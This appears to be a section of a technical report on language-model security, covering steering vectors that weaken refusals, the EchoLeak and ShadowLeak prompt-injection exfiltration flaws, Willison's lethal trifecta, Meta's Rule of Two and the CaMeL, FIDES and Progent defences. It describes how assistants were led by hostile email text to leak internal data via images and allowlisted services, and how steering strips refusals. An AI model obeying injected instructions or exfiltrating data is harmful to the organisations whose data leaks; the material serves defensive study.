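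*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs that a steering vector may be unreliable, both of which developers can check in advance. One is poor separation between the activations with the trait and those without it. The other is that the individual activation differences, which are averaged to make the vector, point in different directions.

The two-number example shows why disagreement matters. Its two pairs of answers differ by (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4) and by (6, 6) − (3, 2) = (3, 4), so the vector fits both perfectly. If the differences had been (7, 0) and (−1, 8), the average would still be (3, 4), but its cosine similarity to them would be only 0.60 and 0.72. The average vector would change both numbers for both inputs, even though the first input needs no change to its second number and the second input needs little change to its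 first.

Researchers also disagree about whether steering works better than prompting. *AxBench* (2025) tests, among other things, whether a model can answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a chosen concept. It found that simple baselines outperformed steering with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. Li and colleagues cite this benchmark as a reason to doubt that steering has practical advantages over prompting. In response, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, in experiments that include Gemma 2 9B and material from Stack Exchange forums.

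For security, whether steering still works against an attacker matters more than whether it can get a concept into an answer. An attacker can counter a prompt by adding text that contradicts it. The attacker can't contradict a steering vector this way, because software adds it directly to the model's activations, including while the model reads the prompt. But the attacker's text also affects those activations, and its effect may outweigh the vector's.

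### Steering that weakens refusals

Steering a model for one purpose can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to open models and asked for help with 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models refused. Across 1,000 random directions, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8%. For Llama, the rate ranged from 0.1% for economic harm to 13% for fraud. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. When humans checked its judgements, 94% of the answers it had marked as harmful were harmful.

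The random vectors were large. On Llama, each was three-quarters as long as the average activation, enough to turn a typical activation by about 37 degrees. Yet Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 1%, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the steering harmless.

The researchers also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder whose makers had designed it for safe and understandable control. These features got harmful answers 4.6% of the time too, and 817 of them worked on at least one request. (The paper gives two different counts, 353 and 668, for those that worked on at least five.) The most dangerous features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, but also made it comply with a harmful request it would otherwise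 have refused. Weaker steering was less harmful on one request about bombs, where features at half the average activation's length succeeded 0.2% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested vectors designed to steer models towards particular traits, using six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model normally gave harmful answers to 4% of requests. Steering it towards "self-awareness" raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. This was an extreme case, since steering without a jailbreak usually changed the rate by less than 15 points.

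They traced much of the effect to the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on jailbreaks. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model easier to jailbreak. Steering towards refusal made it safer but could also make it refuse harmless requests.

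If that were the whole explanation, a developer could simply remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction r:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v\cdot r)\,r$$

Li and colleagues tried this, and on the larger models it typically reduced the unwanted changes by only 15–25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild what the subtraction removed. Korznikov and colleagues' results also count against a single direction. Their harmful features had almost no similarity to a known refusal direction, and a random vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 to any particular direction. The two papers tested different kinds of vector, so both may be right, and overlap with the refusal direction may be one of several ways to weaken refusals.

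*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) presents a more promising method. The method learns from the model's behaviour which part of a steering vector damages safety, then removes that part while keeping the intended effect. This may well make steering less risky, but damage can remain if the requests chosen to measure safety don't reveal it.

Steering can also damage traits other than refusal. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that tested several steering methods on three small open models, found that changing one safety-related behaviour often changed others. Social behaviours got worse by up to 76%. Steering meant to reduce made-up facts also shifted the models' political views, by as much as 21% to the right in one case and 19% to the left in another. Developers who use steering therefore have to test much more than the trait they wanted to change.

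### Whoever holds the weights

All of these methods depend on the developer controlling the software that runs the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the cap. They can also steer it the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that reversing the sign of a direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behaviour.

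The same problem affects every behaviour-level defence. A person who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt and the guardrail model, because both are separate from the weights. Safety training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but that person can change the weights too. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training weakened a model's safeguards, even when the new training data were harmless. Other researchers had already shown that suppressing the refusal direction can stop a model from refusing. None of this requires a clever prompt, and the developer can't detect it or stop it by closing an account.

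Some companies keep the weights private but let customers steer the model, which gives customers some of the control they would have with the weights. Korznikov and colleagues used a public steering service to get harmful answers from a deployed model with an apparently harmless feature. Without access to the weights, they also combined random vectors into one that increased compliance with requests they had not used to make it. A company that offers steering can limit which vectors customers use and how strongly, but a blocklist would have to be very long, since 817 out of 1,000 features were harmful. The company should probably also check the steered model's answers.

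A cap can therefore help when the developer hosts the model and users reach it only through text, but it offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the model.

### Steering and character training

Steering has advantages when the developer controls the software. Adding a vector takes a few thousand additions per token, one for each number in the layer's activation, while running the model takes billions of operations. Developers can change the vector's strength between requests or remove it immediately if it causes trouble. Lu and colleagues also suggest using the projection to detect in real time when a model is drifting, although they regard capping in real products as an open challenge. None of their three models was among the most capable, and they tested Qwen with its reasoning mode off.

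Steering is useful in testing too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, so reducing this awareness can make the test more informative. An unreliable vector does less harm here than in a product, because researchers can repeat the test with different vectors and no user depends on the answer.

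The main alternative to steering is character training, in which developers train the model on examples of how it should behave. This changes the weights, so no extra software has to adjust the activations at every token. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a model might learn to admit uncertainty in a chat but still report success after a failed coding task. Steering has a similar weakness, because both methods depend on examples that cover only some of the situations the model will meet.

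Training can have broader effects when developers know exactly which failure they want to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

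This is consistent with Lindsey's more pessimistic view, because all ten failures already had public benchmarks that let the agents measure their progress and try again, while "good character" is much harder to score. The experiment also slightly weakens the case for choosing steering because it takes less effort than retraining. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor, so for a known failure in a model of modest size, retraining may take little more effort than finding a good steering vector and checking its side effects.

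## EchoLeak and prompt injection in deployed assistants

Companies that sell AI assistants usually surround the model with other defences. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats, had both behaviour-level and system-level defences. In early 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security got past all of them with a single email. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, could have let an outsider make Copilot send out a company's internal data without any employee clicking on anything.

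Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. Both disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report, also says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Customers would have struggled to check this themselves, because the attack showed users at most a broken image.

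Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that the attacker needed no account and no help from the victim.

### Where each safeguard failed

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the company's material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. That material includes emails from outsiders, who can't question Copilot themselves. If the search picks up one of these emails, its text ends up in the same prompt as confidential files.

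| Boundary | Safeguard | Level | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From incoming mail to the model | Classifier that looks for prompt injection | Behaviour | It took the email for harmless |
| Between outside text and internal data in the prompt | No enforced separation | None | The model applied a stranger's instructions to internal data |
| From the model's answer to the user's screen | Filter that removes links to outside addresses | System | It missed some ways of writing a link |
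| From the user's browser to the internet | List of addresses from which the page may load content | System | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on to an outside address |

The attack was hard for the classifier to detect because, as Ravia points out, the instructions in the email could pass for instructions to the employee who received it. Business mail is full of requests, and a classifier can't block them all. Ravia recommends a guardrail product that Aim built to detect this kind of attack. Other detectors have done badly against adaptive attackers, so this one would need testing against them before anyone relied on it.

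Aim calls the failure inside the prompt an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directed the model to data that the text's sender had no right to see. None of the other three safeguards, which were meant to block hostile text or prevent stolen data from leaving, addressed this directly.

The link filter was ordinary software, and it failed because its programmers had not covered every form a link can take. The browser correctly enforced its list of addresses from which the page could load content, but data could still leave through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request. The service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

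### What Microsoft changed

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes two changes that Microsoft reportedly made. Copilot began to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Reddy and Gujral relied on public information and ran no experiments, so they inferred which defences would have stopped the attack.

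The second change is more fundamental because it separates outside text from internal data. They argue that if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, its design would prevent EchoLeak. An employee who wanted to compare a new supplier's offer with the company's budget would then have to ask for the outside email explicitly or make the comparison without the assistant.

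*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, July 2025) calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of language models. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available, but says that nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically. It therefore tries to design products so that a successful injection does no damage. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it.

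Microsoft also blocks known routes for leaking data, and says that when a researcher reports one, it looks for variants. EchoLeak suggests that finding every variant is hard. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that can search the web and read a user's Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might not have seen it. They reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

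### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally.

Copilot had all three. The email assistant from the opening example also has them, because it can read the invoices, reads the stranger's message and can send mail.

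An assistant's ability to communicate with the outside is easy to overlook. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but it could put an image in its answer, and the browser contacted an outside address to load it. So removing the email assistant's send tool is not enough to protect the invoices. The developer must also stop the window showing the summary from loading outside images or displaying links that carry data to whoever owns the address.

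Willison lists 17 cases of this kind, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But no company can do that for users who assemble an agent from other people's tools, which the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, makes easy. Even a single tool may be enough to leak private data. GitHub's official tool could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish the result.

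Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model still follows the stranger's instructions. Willison is more sceptical of guardrail products that advertise a 95% detection rate, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

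- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's version because it includes actions such as deleting a file or paying a deposit. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must not work unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place.

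Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. This keeps a stranger's message from reaching the model, but the user gets no summary of mail from new customers, and a trusted colleague may still forward something hostile. Without B, the assistant can't open the real mailbox, so it is only useful for testing.

Giving up unrestricted C is the most practical choice. The assistant can read everything but can send messages only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft. This resembles the contact list in the opening section, and it can fail the same way as Copilot's address list. If one trusted address automatically forwards its mail to outsiders, the invoices can leak through it.

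Approval can fail in a different way, because people may confirm a warning without reading it, as Meta acknowledges. Someone who approves forty drafts in a morning will probably check the last one less carefully than the first. Approval also doesn't suit agents that work in the background. Meta hopes that oversight agents may eventually do some of the approving, but that would replace a person with another model that attackers could try to fool.

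An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate. Hostile text from the web may still be in its prompt, but that text can no longer make the agent send anything out.

Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk, but this is true only where software, not the system prompt, enforces the restrictions. The rule also doesn't cover many failures, such as a stranger's email putting false information into the summary or the assistant misreading "clear my backlog before Friday". More elaborate designs such as CaMeL let an agent read untrusted text but prevent that text from determining the agent's actions.

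### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an article by David C comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. He doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, because language models do not firmly separate instructions from data.

SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, but only after about a decade of breaches led websites to adopt better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most applications. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

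He advises developers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow, and then to restrict the tools with ordinary software. He recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While it handled the stranger's email, the assistant could then do only what the stranger could do, so it could not open the invoices. Applied strictly, the principle would have stopped EchoLeak at the boundary where Copilot had no safeguard.

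David C also advises developers to log the model's tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and failed calls may reveal an attack early. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and against filters that block known bad phrases.

Companies that build assistants largely share his pessimism about a complete fix. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser agent in December 2025, compared it to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems to contain it. These companies have a commercial interest in making assistants sound safe, which makes their admissions more credible.

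Models have become much harder to hijack since EchoLeak, but Google DeepMind's swarm of attacking agents could hijack Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios. Few criminals have such a swarm, so the average user's risk is probably far lower. A company whose assistant can read its merger plans still has to consider the few criminals who might have one.

Newer guidance puts more weight on authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. Security teams must therefore verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot was authorised to read the files but did so on an outsider's instructions.

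### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools played some part. Binance blames North Korean hackers, but North Korea denies responsibility.

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the breach to June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected the software and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned important details about the engineer and the rest of the team. They later used fake job interviews, among other methods. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques, and its chief executive said the theft did not result from "one mistake or one breach".

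Headlines differed widely on how much AI contributed to the hack. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, emphasised the interview. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' "vibe coding", or having AI write software from plain-language requests. The June download is only weak evidence for that explanation, since the attackers could have used any popular program as bait.

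Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools on 20 October to help them reach the computers of two more engineers. He considers this the only new element of the attack. The other elements included a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and he says "none of it required a model".

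Segal's reading fits the known facts better. Binance said in its first notice, *Security Incident Update*, that an engineer's compromised laptop may have given the attackers access to a service that could submit unauthorised withdrawals. Securing the AI tool might have slowed them, but they had several other ways to move through the company. Binance also doesn't explain how they took control of the tool. They may have injected instructions or used a stolen login, so the theft is poor evidence about prompt injection.

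It is better evidence for David C's advice to plan for an attacker who controls the agent's tools. Anyone who takes over an internal assistant with access to engineers' computers gets that access too, however they do it. A detector that scans incoming text for hidden instructions won't stop an intruder who logs in as an employee.

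## CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

Meta's Rule of Two makes an agent safer by removing one of its abilities. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta but limits what untrusted text can influence. A language model writes a short program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and files. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy before making it.

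Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees against prompt injection.

### The dual-model pattern

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison expects that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between them.

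Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text as $VAR1 and returns only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2. It never receives the text of the email or the summary, so neither can make it call a tool.

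Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would remove its protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues found another weakness. The quarantined model can't call tools, but its answers end up in tool calls. If it looks up Bob's address in a file that an attacker has edited, it may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will then use the intended tool to send the intended document to the attacker.

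### Sending Bob the document

In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model needs this hint because it has to write the whole program before the system opens the notes.

It writes in a restricted version of Python, a language that most models already know well. For this request, the program might look like this:

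```python
notes = find_recent_meeting_notes()
doc_name = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, output_schema=str)
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "What is Bob's email address?", notes, output_schema=EmailStr)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address,
           subject="The document you asked for",
           attachment=document)
```

The output schema forces the quarantined model's answer into a fixed form, such as an email address.

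A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to it. They record where a value came from and who may read it. If the program computes z from x and y, then z inherits the sources of both, and only people who may read both x and y may read z:

$$\mathrm{sources}(z) = \mathrm{sources}(x) \cup \mathrm{sources}(y), \qquad \mathrm{readers}(z) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

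Suppose the user is Alex, and Alex, Bob and an outside contractor can all edit the notes. The document is a budget that only Alex and Bob may read. The labels would be roughly as follows.

| Value | Content | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The meeting notes | Shared notes file | Alex, Bob, the contractor |
| `doc_name` | "Budget 2027" | Shared notes file, quarantined model | Alex, Bob, the contractor |
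| `address` | Bob's address | Shared notes file, quarantined model | Alex, Bob, the contractor |
| `document` | The budget | Company drive, plus the sources of `doc_name` | Alex, Bob |
| Subject line | "The document you asked for" | Alex's request | Anyone |

Suppose also that the policy for `send_email` allows a message only if the recipient may read everything in it. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks whether Bob's address is among the budget's allowed readers. It is, so the interpreter sends the email.

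Suppose the contractor has hidden an instruction in the notes, and the quarantined model follows it and returns the contractor's address. The program stays the same, because the privileged model finished writing it before the quarantined model read the notes. It runs normally until `send_email`, when the interpreter finds that the contractor isn't allowed to read the budget and either blocks the message or asks Alex to approve it. This check doesn't depend on recognising the instruction as an attack, so clever wording doesn't help the contractor.

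The contractor could tamper with the document's name instead. Bob might then get the wrong document, but only one he may already read.

Under this policy, if Bob can't yet read the budget, Alex's honest request fails the same check as the attack, and Alex has to approve the email. People often email a document because the recipient doesn't have it yet. Willison describes a different policy, which allows an email if the user already trusts the recipient's address. That would let Alex send Bob the budget without having to approve it, but it would also let the assistant send Bob something he shouldn't see.

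### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise two-part definition. The first part, control-flow integrity, requires the agent's tool calls to follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. The second part requires the interpreter to enforce the policy on every tool call.

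In the example, whatever the notes contain, the assistant can only read the notes, fetch one document and send one email, and the email can only go to someone who may read the document. This holds for texts that no tester has thought of, provided three conditions are met:

- The interpreter works correctly.
- The policies are correct, and so are the labels they rely on.
- The user's request is trustworthy, with no stranger's text pasted into it.

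The interpreter doesn't fully meet the first condition. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways that secrets can leak without being tracked. One involves code that doesn't run. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is high, anyone who sees the variable unchanged can tell that the balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens, so when the balance is low, that information leaks without a label.

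The other leak is in the software around the interpreter, which lets the agent retry after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities, enough to identify any whole-pound balance below £1 million. An outsider doesn't write the program, so either leak could occur only if the program happened to have the right structure. Both leaks are therefore probably rare, but they aren't ruled out.

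Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are effects that carry information without being part of any message. Tallam and Miller (2025) list three in *Operationalizing CaMeL*: how often a loop runs, whether an error occurs, and how long the program takes. For example, if a program contacts an outside website once for each unpaid invoice, the website's owner can count the invoices without reading any of them.

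There is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's interpreter tracks information correctly, and its designers call such formal work a "crucial direction". Garby and colleagues built a new language whose interpreter has such a proof, checked by software. The proof shows that, unless a program explicitly overrides a label, secret inputs can't affect anything an outside observer sees except whether the program finishes.

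### Tasks completed and tokens used

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without a defence. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as normal.

Later tests of CaMeL found a much larger loss than seven percentage points, which seems modest next to the loss caused by the guardrail model PIGuard. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, and Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with the policies on and off. The table gives their results with the model MiMo-v2.5.

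| Test | System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all AgentDojo tasks | CaMeL | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| *SecureClaw*, all AgentDojo tasks | Progent | 59 of 97 (61%) | 24 of 629 |
| *SecureClaw*, all AgentDojo tasks | SecureClaw | 59 of 97 (61%) | 4 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
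| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

Both teams were promoting rival designs, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own test. The banking figures come from 16 tasks, each run three times, so the 38% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 27 points. The fall from 71% to 38% is more informative than either number alone, because the tasks and the model were the same. Garby and colleagues saw a similar fall with GPT-5.2, which they attribute to policies so strict that many tasks become impossible.

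The 77% therefore looks too high for a company that turns on strict policies. But no attack on CaMeL succeeded in either test when the policies were on.

Garby and colleagues also worked out which attacks the fixed program stops by itself. In 97 of their 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that a plan for the task alone would never include. For example, someone who asks for a summary of recent payments gets a program that can't make a payment. In the other 47 pairs, the attacker could misuse a call that the plan included, so blocking the attack depended on the policies.

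### False content in a permitted action

CaMeL limits where data can go but doesn't check whether that data is true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the schedule, so the boss might turn up to a meeting that doesn't exist.

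A summary can mislead the user in the same way. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so an instruction hidden in a PDF could appear in the summary and persuade the user to forward the file himself.

The same limit explains the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs against the agent that Garby and colleagues built in their own language. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay whatever it said, and the attacker had replaced its contents with a false demand. CaMeL's designers had seen the same case in their own tests and excluded it from their threat model. That seems fair, because a user who tells an assistant to obey a file gives control to anyone who can edit it.

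Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks that use text disguised as trusted data, such as the name of a message's sender. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading defences for agents, while the same defences kept the success rate of ordinary injected instructions below 1%. Choi and colleagues conclude that a defence must separate trusted data from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data.

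### Requests that nobody can plan in advance

Some requests don't contain enough information for the privileged model to write a program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". The tasks might include booking a train or paying a bill, but the privileged model has to write the program without reading the list.

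They call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer would be correct whatever the data contain. If D is the set of possible states of the user's data, and S(d) is the set of correct sequences for state d, the condition is

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

The request about Bob already fails this test because the correct address depends on the notes. CaMeL can still handle it because the steps are always the same and the quarantined model only has to fill in the values. With the to-do list, the steps themselves depend on what the assistant reads.

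A planner could prepare a branch for every tool the list might mention, but an attacker could then use the list to choose the agent's actions without making it depart from its plan. When Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policies and told it to follow the instructions in a file, the privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named.

*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on tasks that change as the agent works. Under attack, an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed around half of the tasks, and it completed far fewer with any of the defences tested on that model.

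### The work of writing policies

Debenedetti and colleagues say their design does not fully solve prompt injection, partly because someone has to write and maintain its security policies. Each tool needs its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says having to think about security policies makes even him nervous.

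The policies also check only one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to express rules about a whole run, especially rules that something must eventually happen. For example, a travel company might want its agent to pay for or cancel every reservation it makes, which no check on a single call can enforce.

When a policy blocks a legitimate request, the simplest remedy is to ask the user to approve it. This has the same weakness as the approvals in Meta's rule, because a user who approves everything will also approve the email to the contractor. The CaMeL paper lists this "user fatigue" among the system's limitations. A stricter policy can therefore make the system less secure if it produces so many prompts that the user stops reading them.

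### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict agents in this way. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. CaMeL is their example of the "code-then-execute" design.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Only the choice of action, if the text is in the user's request |
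| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual-model | A quarantined model reads untrusted text, and the privileged model handles its answers only by name | The values that the quarantined model returns |
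| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values, within whatever policies the interpreter enforces |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a database query | The query, but not the reply written afterwards |

The simpler designs suit narrow jobs. For example, a customer service bot that can only send a link to an order or to a settings page needs no interpreter or labels, but it can't do anything else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they advise developers to build agents for particular tasks.

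### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is better suited than CaMeL to requests that an agent can't plan in advance, because its model chooses one step at a time. FIDES labels data to record whether they are trusted and who may read them. If reading a tool's result would restrict what the agent can do next, FIDES stores the result under a name and keeps the text away from the main model. A quarantined model can then answer a narrow question about the text in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

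With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The basic agent takes in untrusted text directly, so the policies block more of its later actions. With the policies off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because of its extra machinery.

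FIDES has a deliberate gap in its protection of secrets. As Garby and colleagues note, it doesn't track what someone could infer from the agent's choice of action. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company's cash is low, the email reveals that cash is low even if its text doesn't mention money.

*Progent* (2025) describes a lighter system that developers can wrap around an existing agent's tools. It checks each call against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. A language model can draft these rules from the user's request and update them as the work proceeds. This saves labour, but the model reads the results of tool calls when it updates the rules, and an attacker could plant text in those results that causes it to loosen them.

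Progent's designers report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack, so this is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

They also warn that researchers have tested all these systems mostly with attacks written in advance. The twelve broken defences had looked strong under the same kind of testing. The warning applies more to CaMeL's labels, its policies and the people who approve exceptions than to its fixed program, which untrusted text cannot change.

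### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan without seeing the screen, with branches for what might appear there, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model then looked at the screen and reported which branch applied.

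The plans are much longer, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

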